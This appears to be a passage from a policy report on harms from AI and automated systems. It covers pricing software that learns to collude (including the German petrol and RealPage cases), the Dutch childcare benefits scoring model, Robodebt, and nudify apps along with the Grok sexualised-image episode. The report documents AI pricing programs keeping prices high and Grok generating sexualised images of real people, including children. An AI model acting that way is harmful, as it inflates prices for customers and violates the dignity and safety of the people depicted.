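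Customers may not be protected if competing firms buy different models, because Lee found that mixing models had no general effect on collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than markets where every firm used the same one of those models, and mixed markets that included Claude were less collusive. The model that raised prices did not profit most, because the others priced slightly below it. A law that punished only the firm that led prices upwards would therefore miss some of the firms that gained most.

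### High prices without punishment

Programs can also keep prices high without punishing anybody. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove this for a form of Q-learning in which experimentation eventually stops. Suppose every value in both programs' tables starts at zero, and both happen to charge the high price throughout the experimental phase. Each profit raises the value of the high price, while the untried prices stay at zero. Once experimentation ends, both programs charge the high price forever because it has the highest value in their tables, and neither has learned that undercutting would be more profitable.

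This proof gives a positive lower bound on the probability of the outcome, but does not show that the outcome is common. The same accident can also keep the price at the competitive level. A firm could exploit such a program by undercutting it, so this kind of collusion seems less durable than the kind with punishments, though customers pay the same inflated price under both.

Some pricing programs can raise prices without learning. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) describes a market where one firm can change its prices faster than its competitor. The slower firm knows its competitor will undercut any price it sets, so it has less reason to compete for customers and sets a price above the competitive level. The faster firm charges slightly less and still earns a good margin. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, which models firms with different pricing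 speeds, also finds that simple programs can raise prices without collusion. A ban on collusion might not cover such pricing, however broadly a legislature defined collusion.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations have had to report price changes to a public authority in real time since August 2013. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. According to Harrington (2024), many stations adopted software from a2i Systems.

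In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) had prices for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018, but no list of the stations that used the software. They inferred adoption from how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a competitor. For each measure, they looked for the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017, when the software was spreading.

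Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an ambitious manager might both buy the software and find other ways to raise profits. Assad and colleagues therefore estimated the software's effect using the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it, which they took as a sign that the brand's headquarters was encouraging its use. They then compared markets, counting stations in the same postcode as competitors.

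| Market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents a litre, about 38% |

This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand or follow wholesale prices, stations without competitors should have gained as well.

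The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Assad and the same co-authors put it at 28% in a 2020 version of the paper and at 38% in the January 2021 version. The abstract of the journal version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) gives no percentage, but extends the finding to markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted. Among later papers, Bichler and colleagues cite 28% for the journal article, while Frick writes "almost a third". Giving a range of 28% to 38% is safer than quoting either number as settled.

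Margins did not begin to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with the programs having to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once, which would make undercutting pointless, but they were no quicker to follow a price rise. But a person could have written that rule on the first day, so the behaviour does not prove that the programs learned it. A year of hourly prices is also only 8,760 periods, far fewer than any of the Q-learning simulations needed.

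Inferring adoption from pricing has other limits. A new manager or pricing strategy could produce the same breaks as new software, and a station whose software changed its pricing only slightly might show none. Such mistakes would normally obscure the software's effect rather than exaggerate it. A more serious problem is that a headquarters might change its whole pricing strategy when it introduces software, and the comparison between brands would then attribute the effects of both to the software. The study also used speed of response as one sign of adoption, so it isn't surprising that adopters responded quickly. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies.

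Evidence from Sweden gives some reason for caution about other markets. In detailed records for 2021 to 2023, only a handful of petrol stations used AI pricing. Their average margins were slightly lower than before, though they charged relatively more in the afternoon peak.

### RealPage and pooled rents

The most prominent legal case involves a different mechanism from the one in Calvano's simulations, where the danger is that separate programs learn to respond to each other's public prices. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The accusation was that competing landlords gave RealPage their private data and let it advise all of them. Lawyers call this kind of arrangement "hub and spoke". Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the firms that adopt the software as the spokes.

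ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, brought the software to wide attention in October 2022. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) quotes a RealPage executive who, when asked what part the software had played in a 14.5% rise in rents, replied, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." The remark is weak evidence about rents, because someone selling the software has a reason to exaggerate its effect, but it is better evidence of what RealPage thought its customers wanted.

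In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage under the Sherman Act. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential information about rents and leases, that its software used this information to recommend prices to competing landlords, and that features of the software discouraged landlords from lowering rents. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this software, of which it allegedly held about 80%. In January 2025 the government added six large landlords as defendants. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

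The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. Under its terms, RealPage would:

- stop using competitors' private data when the software recommends a rent;
- train its models only on private data at least 12 months old;
- avoid models that estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices;
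- accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government's case against the landlords.

RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. The terms address the central part of the alleged scheme, but they still allow some shared learning, because a model can use old private data to learn how tenants respond to rent increases.

Two states had already written new rules. New York's law, signed in October 2025 and in effect since that December, bars landlords from setting rents with software that collects data from several landlords and recommends prices to them. California's law, in effect since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids using one as part of a conspiracy or coercing anyone to follow its recommendations. It also lets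 plaintiffs begin a case with less evidence that the firms did not act independently.

RealPage sued to block New York's law in November 2025. It argued that a recommended rent is advice, that the First Amendment protects advice, and that the law covers recommendations based on public data as well as private. The last argument looks the most serious, because a landlord may lawfully read competitors' advertisements. The broader claim that the First Amendment protects advice would also protect ordinary price fixing, since people nearly always fix prices by talking, and courts have never accepted that as a defence.

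### Were the old rules enough?

In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission, suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, software probably isn't either. The RealPage case largely supports her. The government used a statute from 1890 to obtain detailed limits on the software. By October 2025, landlords had also agreed to pay tenants more than $141 million to settle private claims.

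The first argument for new rules is that those results were uncertain. A settlement does not bind other courts. In December 2023 the judge in the tenants' case let it continue but declined to treat the arrangement as automatically illegal, so the tenants would have had to prove that it harmed competition. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Las Vegas hotel guests against hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software, holding that the separate licences did not restrain trade. The trial judge in that case had found no plausible claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. California's change to the first stage of a lawsuit is a sensible response to cases like these.

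Neither state law would clearly apply to two petrol stations that bought separate programs and never shared any data. In Bennett Moses's terms, the RealPage case raised uncertainty about how an old rule applied, whereas with separate learning programs the problem may be that the rule covers too little. The new laws mostly address the uncertainty.

Calvano and colleagues suggest a way to address the second. Authorities can't replay a human manager's decisions, but they can obtain a pricing program and test it in a simulated market. A court could then order a firm to change a program that punishes competitors for cutting prices. The work of Chica and colleagues shows a limit to this approach, because a program that charges too much only because it never discovered undercutting would pass a test for punishment. Testing for high prices instead would catch that program, but might also catch firms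 whose prices are high for innocent reasons.

### The dates and the tests

The two mechanisms need separate dates.

| Date | Pooled rental data | Separate learning programs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2000s | 2017, if the German software learned; 2020 at the latest in simulations |
| First harm | October 2022 for the first prominent report; the harm is disputed | About 2018 in Germany, by inference |
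| First rule | 2024, when San Francisco banned such software for rents; December 2025 for New York State | None among the laws described here |
| Effective control | Not shown | Not shown |

New York's law came just over three years after the ProPublica report. Landlords had used rent-setting software for more than a decade before the report, so the lag would be several times as long if measured from when the software became available.

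**Dependence** is plausible but unproven in both cases. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that coordination through rental software cost affected tenants an average of $70 a month, but that figure comes from an economic model rather than a direct comparison. In Germany, petrol stations' margins rose only where every competitor adopted pricing software, which suggests that the software caused the rise. However, Assad and colleagues note that the rise is similar in size to earlier estimates of the effect of petrol stations coordinating without such software.

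The evidence for **control failure** is stronger in the rental case. From the 1990s, American guidance for health care treated some exchanges of price data as safe if a third party ran them and the data were more than three months old. Firms in other industries relied on it too. The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in February 2023, partly because software could now extract much more from old data. When firms use separate programs, the safeguard is that colluding without communicating is difficult. Programs have overcome that difficulty in simulations, but the German evidence does not establish that software on sale has done so.

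Pooling data does not meet the **legal fit** test for a new risk, because existing law could cover the conduct, although courts disagreed about how. Separate learning programs probably do meet it, because the law requires an agreement and there may not be one. Neither meets the **speed** test, because rents and petrol prices rose over months and years, which gave the authorities time to investigate.

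As of October 2026, pooling rental data is therefore an old kind of collusion using new software. Pricing programs that learn separately could become a new category of risk if someone used records of their behavior to show that the programs had raised prices in a real market above what human sellers achieve.

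## Scoring benefit claimants: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Harm inside a public office is harder to see than collusion between petrol stations, whose prices are public. Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that many could not afford. Some lost their homes or jobs. From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning system to choose which applications to check. The system discriminated, but most of the damage probably had other causes, even though the scandal has become a standard example of harm by algorithm.

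### How the model selected applications

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax authority pays it in advance, before checking the claim, and recovers any overpayment later, which leaves the benefit open to fraud. One gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. The case added to political pressure to fight fraud, which had been growing since 2011.

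The most detailed account of the model is Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection regulator published in July 2020. The process had five steps:

1. Staff trained the model on past applications that they had marked correct or incorrect. It compared a few dozen features, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery.
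2. The training produced a scorecard with points for each feature. One feature was whether the applicant was Dutch, which changed the total by nine points on the scorecard for May 2018.
3. Each month the model gave every new or amended application a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials. The tax authority also said that officials checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8.
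5. An official reviewed the application by hand, without knowing which features had produced the score. The official could hold back payment and ask for documents, then release the money with any arrears if the claim was sound.

Being foreign was not enough to produce a high score. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it treated Dutch citizens with a second passport as Dutch. IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* lists dual nationality among the risk indicators, as does much of the press coverage. The regulator found that the tax authority had unlawfully kept records of dual nationality and that staff had looked them up in separate fraud investigations, but it did not find that the model used them.

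Nationality has some bearing on eligibility, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model had no feature for lawful residence. The regulator concluded that the tax authority could have used less intrusive information, and that the nationality feature was discriminatory.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) warned of a feedback loop. If officials check foreign parents more often, they find more of their mistakes, and a model trained on those mistakes flags more foreign parents for checks. This is a real danger with such systems. However, the tax authority dropped the nationality feature in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors, which is some evidence against a runaway loop, at least for this feature. Other features could have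 carried similar information, and nobody documented the training before March 2016.

### What turned a check into a debt

The model selected which applications officials would review, but the size of any resulting debt depended on how officials and courts interpreted the benefits law. For years, they interpreted it to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full childcare bill lost the whole year's benefit.

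Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €8,000, and the parent paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000, so that 95% of the bill was paid. Under a proportionate rule, she would lose 5% of her benefit and repay €400, but under the all-or-nothing rule she had to repay the full €8,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld that rule until October 2019. Officials could also attribute a debt to intent or gross negligence, which barred the parent from an ordinary repayment plan.

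Much of the fraud investigation didn't involve the model either. A team set up in 2013 investigated childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud, as well as families who used them. In two of these cases, staff requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality. In July 2013 an official also ordered a monthly list of applicants' nationalities, to look for sudden increases within a group. Staff themselves chose to use nationality in these ways, and the regulator found this discriminatory too.

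Two parliamentary inquiries blamed all three branches of the state. The first, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), reported in December 2020 that the legislature, the courts and the tax authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The second reached a similar verdict in 2024. Amnesty International has been less consistent about how much the model contributed. Its press release presented the false accusations as a result of the algorithm, but its *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of questions and answers about the same research, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

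"Small" seems right. At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected 8,400 between 2013 and 2019, while the government has recognised more than 43,000 victims. Even if every selected application had ruined an innocent family, the model's selections would not account for most of the victims. The comparison is rough, because officials may have checked more than 100 applications in months when many scored above 0.8. The model still mattered to the people it selected, because extra checks on foreign parents, which would have been unfair under any law, were much more dangerous under one that turned a small mistake into a debt of thousands of euros.

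### Seven years to an official finding

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The tax authority starts using the model |
| End of 2016 | A childminding agency in Eindhoven notices that an official has parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet |
| April 2017 | The data protection regulator receives a tip-off |
| July 2017 | The tax authority denies holding such data or selecting parents by nationality |
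| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman finds the authority's treatment of parents disproportionately harsh |
| April 2019 | The head of the benefits department admits that the denial was inaccurate or incomplete |
| July 2020 | The regulator finds that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory |
| January 2021 | The Dutch cabinet resigns over the scandal |
| November 2021 | The regulator fines the finance minister €2.75 million |
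| April 2022 | The regulator imposes a €3.7 million fine for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters |

The model had been running for about four years before the tip-off. The regulator then took 39 months to reach a finding, and for 21 of those months the tax authority's false denial went uncorrected.

Parents could see only their own letters, and according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), those who asked what was wrong with their claims often got no answer. The officials who reviewed the claims could not see the features behind a score. Childcare businesses were among the first to notice a pattern, probably because they dealt with many parents. NL Times reported that half the parents at a nursery in Almere had lost their benefit, and that almost all of them were of foreign origin.

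Existing privacy law allowed the regulator to act on the use of nationality, but the regulator first had to find out what the tax authority was doing. This was a long case of what Liu calls reporting latency, and it occurred inside a government that already had the information. The delay was not entirely innocent, since some staff knew they were using nationality. After the Ombudsman's 2017 report, ignorance is also a poor excuse for the harsh recoveries.

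The regulator could not establish how often staff had run nationality searches, because an official had deleted them, citing privacy rules. Welingelichte Kringen's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* describes a store of tens of millions of other documents that should have gone to the second parliamentary inquiry. A tax official knew about the store in 2022, while the inquiry was still collecting evidence, but Parliament only heard about it in April 2026, two years after the inquiry had finished.

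### Compensation and the number of victims

The long delay has made the harm difficult to count. According to the government statement *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026), 69,000 people had applied for compensation by March 2026. The government had recognised and compensated just over 43,000 of them, paying more than €40,000 each on average. About 19,000 parents had also claimed for further losses, such as a home or a job, and 3,300 of them had received payment.

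The number of recognised victims may be much too high. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven sources and internal memos, that at least 20,000 of these parents were not victims. If so, at most about 23,000 of those recognised were. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report but said that nobody could give a sound figure without reassessing every file (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). It has no plans to reassess the files or reclaim any money.

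Real victims may have waited longer as a result. The foundation that handles most of the further claims was settling about 300 a month in September 2026. The government wants it to settle 675 a month so that every parent has an offer by the end of 2027. Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reported in October that the government was expected to miss that target.

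### Robodebt: the same harm without a learning system

Australia's experience comes close to testing whether this kind of harm requires a learning system. From July 2015, its welfare agency used a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported in each fortnight.

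Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and properly claims benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She appears to have hidden A$13,000, so the scheme calculates a debt. This error affects people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits.

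*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. A later government statement refers to more than 500,000 victims, so the total depends on who is counted.

Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunals had also struck down the use of averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government still kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the debts to zero. People noticed the harm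 within about 18 months, and nearly all of the remaining delay was due to the government's unwillingness to stop.

Robodebt still depended on automation. A clerk could divide a salary by 26, but if clerks had done this for hundreds of thousands of people, somebody would almost certainly have asked whether the answers made sense. Robodebt was also a task-specific system under the broad definition used here. It therefore shows that a system can cause harm on this scale without machine learning, but not that such harm could happen without computers.

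The Dutch scandal depended even less on its model, since the false accusations began eight years before the model was introduced. Random checks followed by the same demands for repayment would also have ruined families, though probably different ones, with fewer foreign parents among them.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

The city of Amsterdam knew this history when it developed Smart Check, a model to pick out applications for social assistance that needed further investigation. It used 15 data points and showed staff how much each one contributed to a score. The city consulted outsiders, tested the model for bias, and ran a pilot on real applications. It promised in a public register to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for its citizens.

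Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post and so a weaker source, says that these groups were migrants and men. The city responded by reweighting the training data, making some past cases count for more so that the model would treat the groups more equally. In the live pilot, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, describing a joint investigation by three newsrooms, confirms the bias against women.

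Reweighting can fail like this because it balances errors among past applicants, and new applicants may differ from them. Chance could also explain part of the change if some groups in the pilot were small. The city dropped Smart Check because it found the model neither fair nor effective. The lack of effectiveness matters as much as the unfairness, because a city might accept some bias from a model that was less biased than its caseworkers and caught more mistakes.

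Amsterdam found the problem during a pilot because it had decided beforehand to look for it. Few other public bodies seem to have done so. Rotterdam told the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Ending the pilot did not make Amsterdam's checks fair, since caseworkers can be biased too.

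### The dates and the tests

| Date | Dutch childcare benefit model |
|---|---|
| Capability | 2013, when the tax authority began to use it |
| First harm | 2013 by the tax authority's account of the nationality feature; March 2016 in surviving records; the wider scandal goes back to 2005 |
| First rule | None yet for benefit scoring specifically; the EU AI Act's duties apply from 2 December 2027, and general privacy law applied throughout |
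| Effective control | Not shown |

Removing one feature in 2018 did not bring such systems under control. In October 2025 the regulator questioned the legality of about half of the tax authority's selection algorithms, according to Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025). The tax authority thinks that conclusion is exaggerated. There is a discrimination test for Dutch public bodies, but IamExpat reports that it will remain voluntary.

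The scandal fails the **dependence** test, because the false accusations began long before the model was introduced, and the recovery rules would have produced large debts even without it. The unequal selection of foreign parents depended partly on the model, but staff also selected by nationality in their own searches.

The evidence for **control failure** is weak. Hiding the reasons for a score made human review less useful, but there is no sign that, before 2013, review had protected parents well. The courts failed because of how they read the law.

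On **legal fit**, existing law covered the conduct, since Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) based the first fine on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the older Dutch privacy act. The harm also fails the **speed** test, because it built up over years and the tax authority could have stopped it at any point.

By these tests, the Dutch scandal was a grave failure but not a new kind of risk. A learning system made it more discriminatory and harder to examine.

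## Sexual images made from ordinary photographs

"Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. They have millions of users and hundreds of sellers, many of them anonymous, which makes them harder to control than the Dutch tax authority, a single office that Parliament could order to stop. Most of the people the apps harm are women and girls. Laws against the pictures have multiplied since 2019, but there is much less evidence that they have reduced the harm.

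### From face swaps to a chatbot

In late 2017, Reddit users began sharing pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performer's face with an actress's. Making one took technical skill, hours of computing and hundreds of pictures of the victim's face, so the early targets were mostly famous. In June 2019 a developer released a program that could make a sexual image from one photograph of a clothed woman and required no skill to use. The full version cost $50. The developer withdrew it within days, after press coverage, but copies and imitations spread.

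Current tools take seconds to replace a clothed person's body with an invented naked one that follows the same outline, according to Euronews' *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (2026). Only the face and pose are real, but viewers often can't tell that the body is invented.

Prices have fallen too. Context's *Deepfake porn tools bypass safeguards to hide in Apple app store* described apps that charged $39.99 for lifetime access or $150 a year in 2024, and CBS News found prices of $20 to $80 in June 2025. By December 2026, the German news site Netzpolitik's article *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* described getting the first few pictures free in return for an email address.

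The most recent change came in late December 2025, when Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained the ability to edit pictures. Users no longer had to look for a special tool to make a sexualised image, and they could publish it in the same place. Grok is a general-purpose system, but it did the same job as the apps for a much larger audience.

### What changed for victims, schools and police

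Before these tools, anyone who wanted a realistic naked picture of a particular person needed a real one or considerable skill at editing photographs. Schools and police could therefore tell teenagers to protect themselves by not taking or sending such pictures. That advice doesn't protect them from tools that can make one from a class photo.

Tech Policy Press describes a British sex worker, whom it calls Laura, who found a fake picture of herself kissing a celebrity. She was used to posting revealing pictures, but this one made her feel sick because she had lost control of her image. A comment published by the EESC, an EU advisory body, notes that an image does not have to be real to be traumatic.

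In schools, the victim and the culprit may be classmates. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, cites a *Der Spiegel* report that in 2024 people made AI nudes of girls and young women at more than 500 South Korean schools and universities, shared the pictures in large chat groups and sometimes used them for blackmail.

Investigation has also become harder. The police can start a search for the source of a leaked intimate picture with the few people who had it, but a fake made from a public photograph could be the work of anyone who could see that photograph.

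Some of this is not new. PBS reported that an Italian website with 200,000 users displayed stolen pictures of actresses, influencers and ordinary women. One victim said that the site's users had been altering images of her for years, and that such sites kept operating despite earlier complaints.

### How common is it?

Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*. Of these, 2.2% reported being victims of deepfake pornography and 1.8% admitted to taking part in it. This is probably the most direct evidence of prevalence, but it has two large sources of error. Victims cannot report pictures they have never seen, which lowers the figure. Mistaken answers could raise it, because if just 1% of respondents wrongly said they were victims, they would account for nearly half of the reported victims. The survey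 also came before the Grok episode.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose hotline finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Better searching alone is unlikely to explain an increase that large. The count includes videos of invented children as well as real ones, and it doesn't cover adults.

For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 sites known for deepfake pornography, celebrity leaks or covert photographs of women. They report that 50 members were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

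"Associated with" is a broad term here. Shultz and colleagues found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. For 22 members, they found pages that put a link to a nudify tool beside the politician's portrait or biography. Many of the other results led to pages whose content was gone or might never have existed. As a count of politicians with fake nudes online, eight is probably too low, because Google does not index private chats, but 50 is too high.

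Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) describes an audit of 400 candidate web addresses by Morgan, Farid and Nightingale in February and March 2026. They found AI-generated intimate images published without consent on 88 sites, 38 of which were dedicated to such images. The audit gives a minimum for the number of sites but not for the number of victims.

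The results of app store audits depend heavily on what counts as a nudify app. In November 2025 Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps in the Apple and Google stores aimed specifically at making nudes. Two months later the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, according to Android Authority's *Google and Apple hosted dozens of AI "nudify" apps despite platform policies*. Since 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. The Tech Transparency Project's count included face-swap apps and general image generators that would produce nudes when prompted.

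Storyboard18's *Apple and Google App stores still host dozens of AI nudify apps* reports that the apps in the American audit had more than 700 million downloads in total. Euronews gives a figure of 705 million downloads of "deepfake porn apps", which probably comes from the same audit. That label is misleading, because many people must have installed a general photo or video app for some other reason.

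Sellers also disguise their products. IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that the European non-profit AI Forensics uncovered in 2026. The apps looked like pet-photo editors or language tutors and showed their deepfake tools only to some users, so they passed the app stores' reviews. In September, 27 of them were on Google Play, with over 350,000 downloads in total.

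Advertising audits suggest that takedowns have had limited effect. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a crackdown on nudify adverts in June 2025. By September, The American Sunlight Project's *Meta's Unsuccessful Crackdown* had counted more than 4,000 further adverts. An EU rule requires adverts to name who paid for them, but some of the advertisers had entered meaningless letters or numbers.

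The best evidence on what users want comes from another AI Forensics study, which Dotekomanie's *EU chce zakázat AI svlékací aplikace* (2026) summarises. The researchers put a decoy image editor, which recorded requests but produced no pictures, on a large public site for sharing AI models. In one week it received more than 1,000 requests, almost three-quarters of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to remove somebody's clothes, and nearly 7% concerned photographs of children. One week on one site can't represent everyone who edits pictures with AI, but the decoy did not use sexual advertising to attract these users.

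Some widely repeated percentages are not worth using, because they measure different things and none comes with a count or a method. Context wrote in 2024 that around 90% of all deepfakes were non-consensual pornography of women. Cnews.cz's *EU tvrdě zaklekla na svlékací aplikace* puts the share of non-consensual pornography at up to 95% and credits the United Nations without naming a document. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* says that 98% of AI porn videos are non-consensual, and takes the number from another news site. The Fuller Project says that 99% of victims are women and girls. The audits show that most targets are women, but they don't support a precise worldwide share.

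### Grok and the regulators

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). That is roughly 190 a minute. Storyboard18 gives a figure of about 22,000 images involving children, also over 11 days.

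"Sexualised" is broader than "nude" and includes pictures in underwear or swimwear. One fake showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. The estimate also doesn't show how many people the images depicted or how many of those people had consented. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, Grok made 300,000 such images in 11 days.

X at first put the responsibility on its users, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*, then announced restrictions on the feature in January. European authorities almost immediately opened investigations under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to Seck and Maier's *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (2026). CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* mentions criminal and civil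 investigations, private lawsuits, and calls from some world leaders to ban the app.

Seck and Maier point out that EU law already required the largest platforms to assess the risks of a new feature before launching it. Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor quoted in University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*, said that the authorities could order X to change the feature or switch it off. But investigations under the DSA take months, and Grok produced the images in days.

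The episode sped up legislation. The European Parliament had called for action on nudify apps in November 2025. In January, about 50 of its members asked the European Commission for a ban, according to Stiripesurse's *Nudification blocks*. The Parliament added a ban to its position on a pending reform of the AI Act in March, and negotiators agreed on the text in May. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the first wave of Grok images. This is very quick for a new EU prohibition, although it came nine years after the first face-swap videos.

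### Punishing, removing and banning

The earliest laws punished people who published fake images. In July 2019 Virginia extended its law on the nonconsensual sharing of intimate images to include fake ones. Almost every American state now has criminal rules on deepfakes, according to Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

England and Wales made it a crime in 2015 to disclose a private sexual photograph to cause distress, but the law expressly excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them. An offence that covered fakes took effect in January 2024, and an offence of creating them followed in early 2026.

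The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms must also remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The FTC enforces this requirement, and the maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation.

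Britain has also adopted a 48-hour rule. According to Digital Watch, under the wider plan, reporting an image once should get it removed from every platform, and internet providers would block sites that refuse to comply. The Next Web reported that the government also planned to ban nudify tools by the end of 2026.

The EU ban is aimed at the tool itself.

| Approach | Who has to act | When | Example |
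|---|---|---|---|
| Punish publication | Police and prosecutors | After somebody publishes the image | Take It Down Act, criminal part, from May 2025 |
| Require removal | Platforms | Within 48 hours of a valid request | Take It Down Act, platform part, from May 2026 |
| Ban the tool | Companies that supply or use the AI system | Before anybody makes the image | EU AI Act, from December 2026 |

Suppose a pupil makes a fake nude of a classmate on Monday and posts it on Tuesday, and she discovers it on Friday. He may have committed a crime by posting it, but he will face consequences only if the police can identify him. If she asks the platform to remove the picture on Friday, it has until Sunday to do so, and by then other pupils have had five days to see and copy it. Only a ban on the tool could have stopped him on Monday. *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile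 de „nudificare” neconsensuală* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, gave much the same reason for the ban, saying that removal after the harm was not nearly enough.

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explain the ban's purpose, describe two kinds of system that providers may not put on the market. One is a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The other is a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse these requests. The second category extends the ban to general chatbots like Grok. Similar rules apply to child sexual abuse material. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons or consensual images, and developers may still build models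 that are technically able to draw nudes.

The ban also covers "deployers" who use a system for this purpose, but the AI Act of 2024 defined deployers as excluding people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Criminal law therefore probably applies to the pupil in the example, while the AI Act applies to the company that supplied the tool.

### The first day of the EU ban

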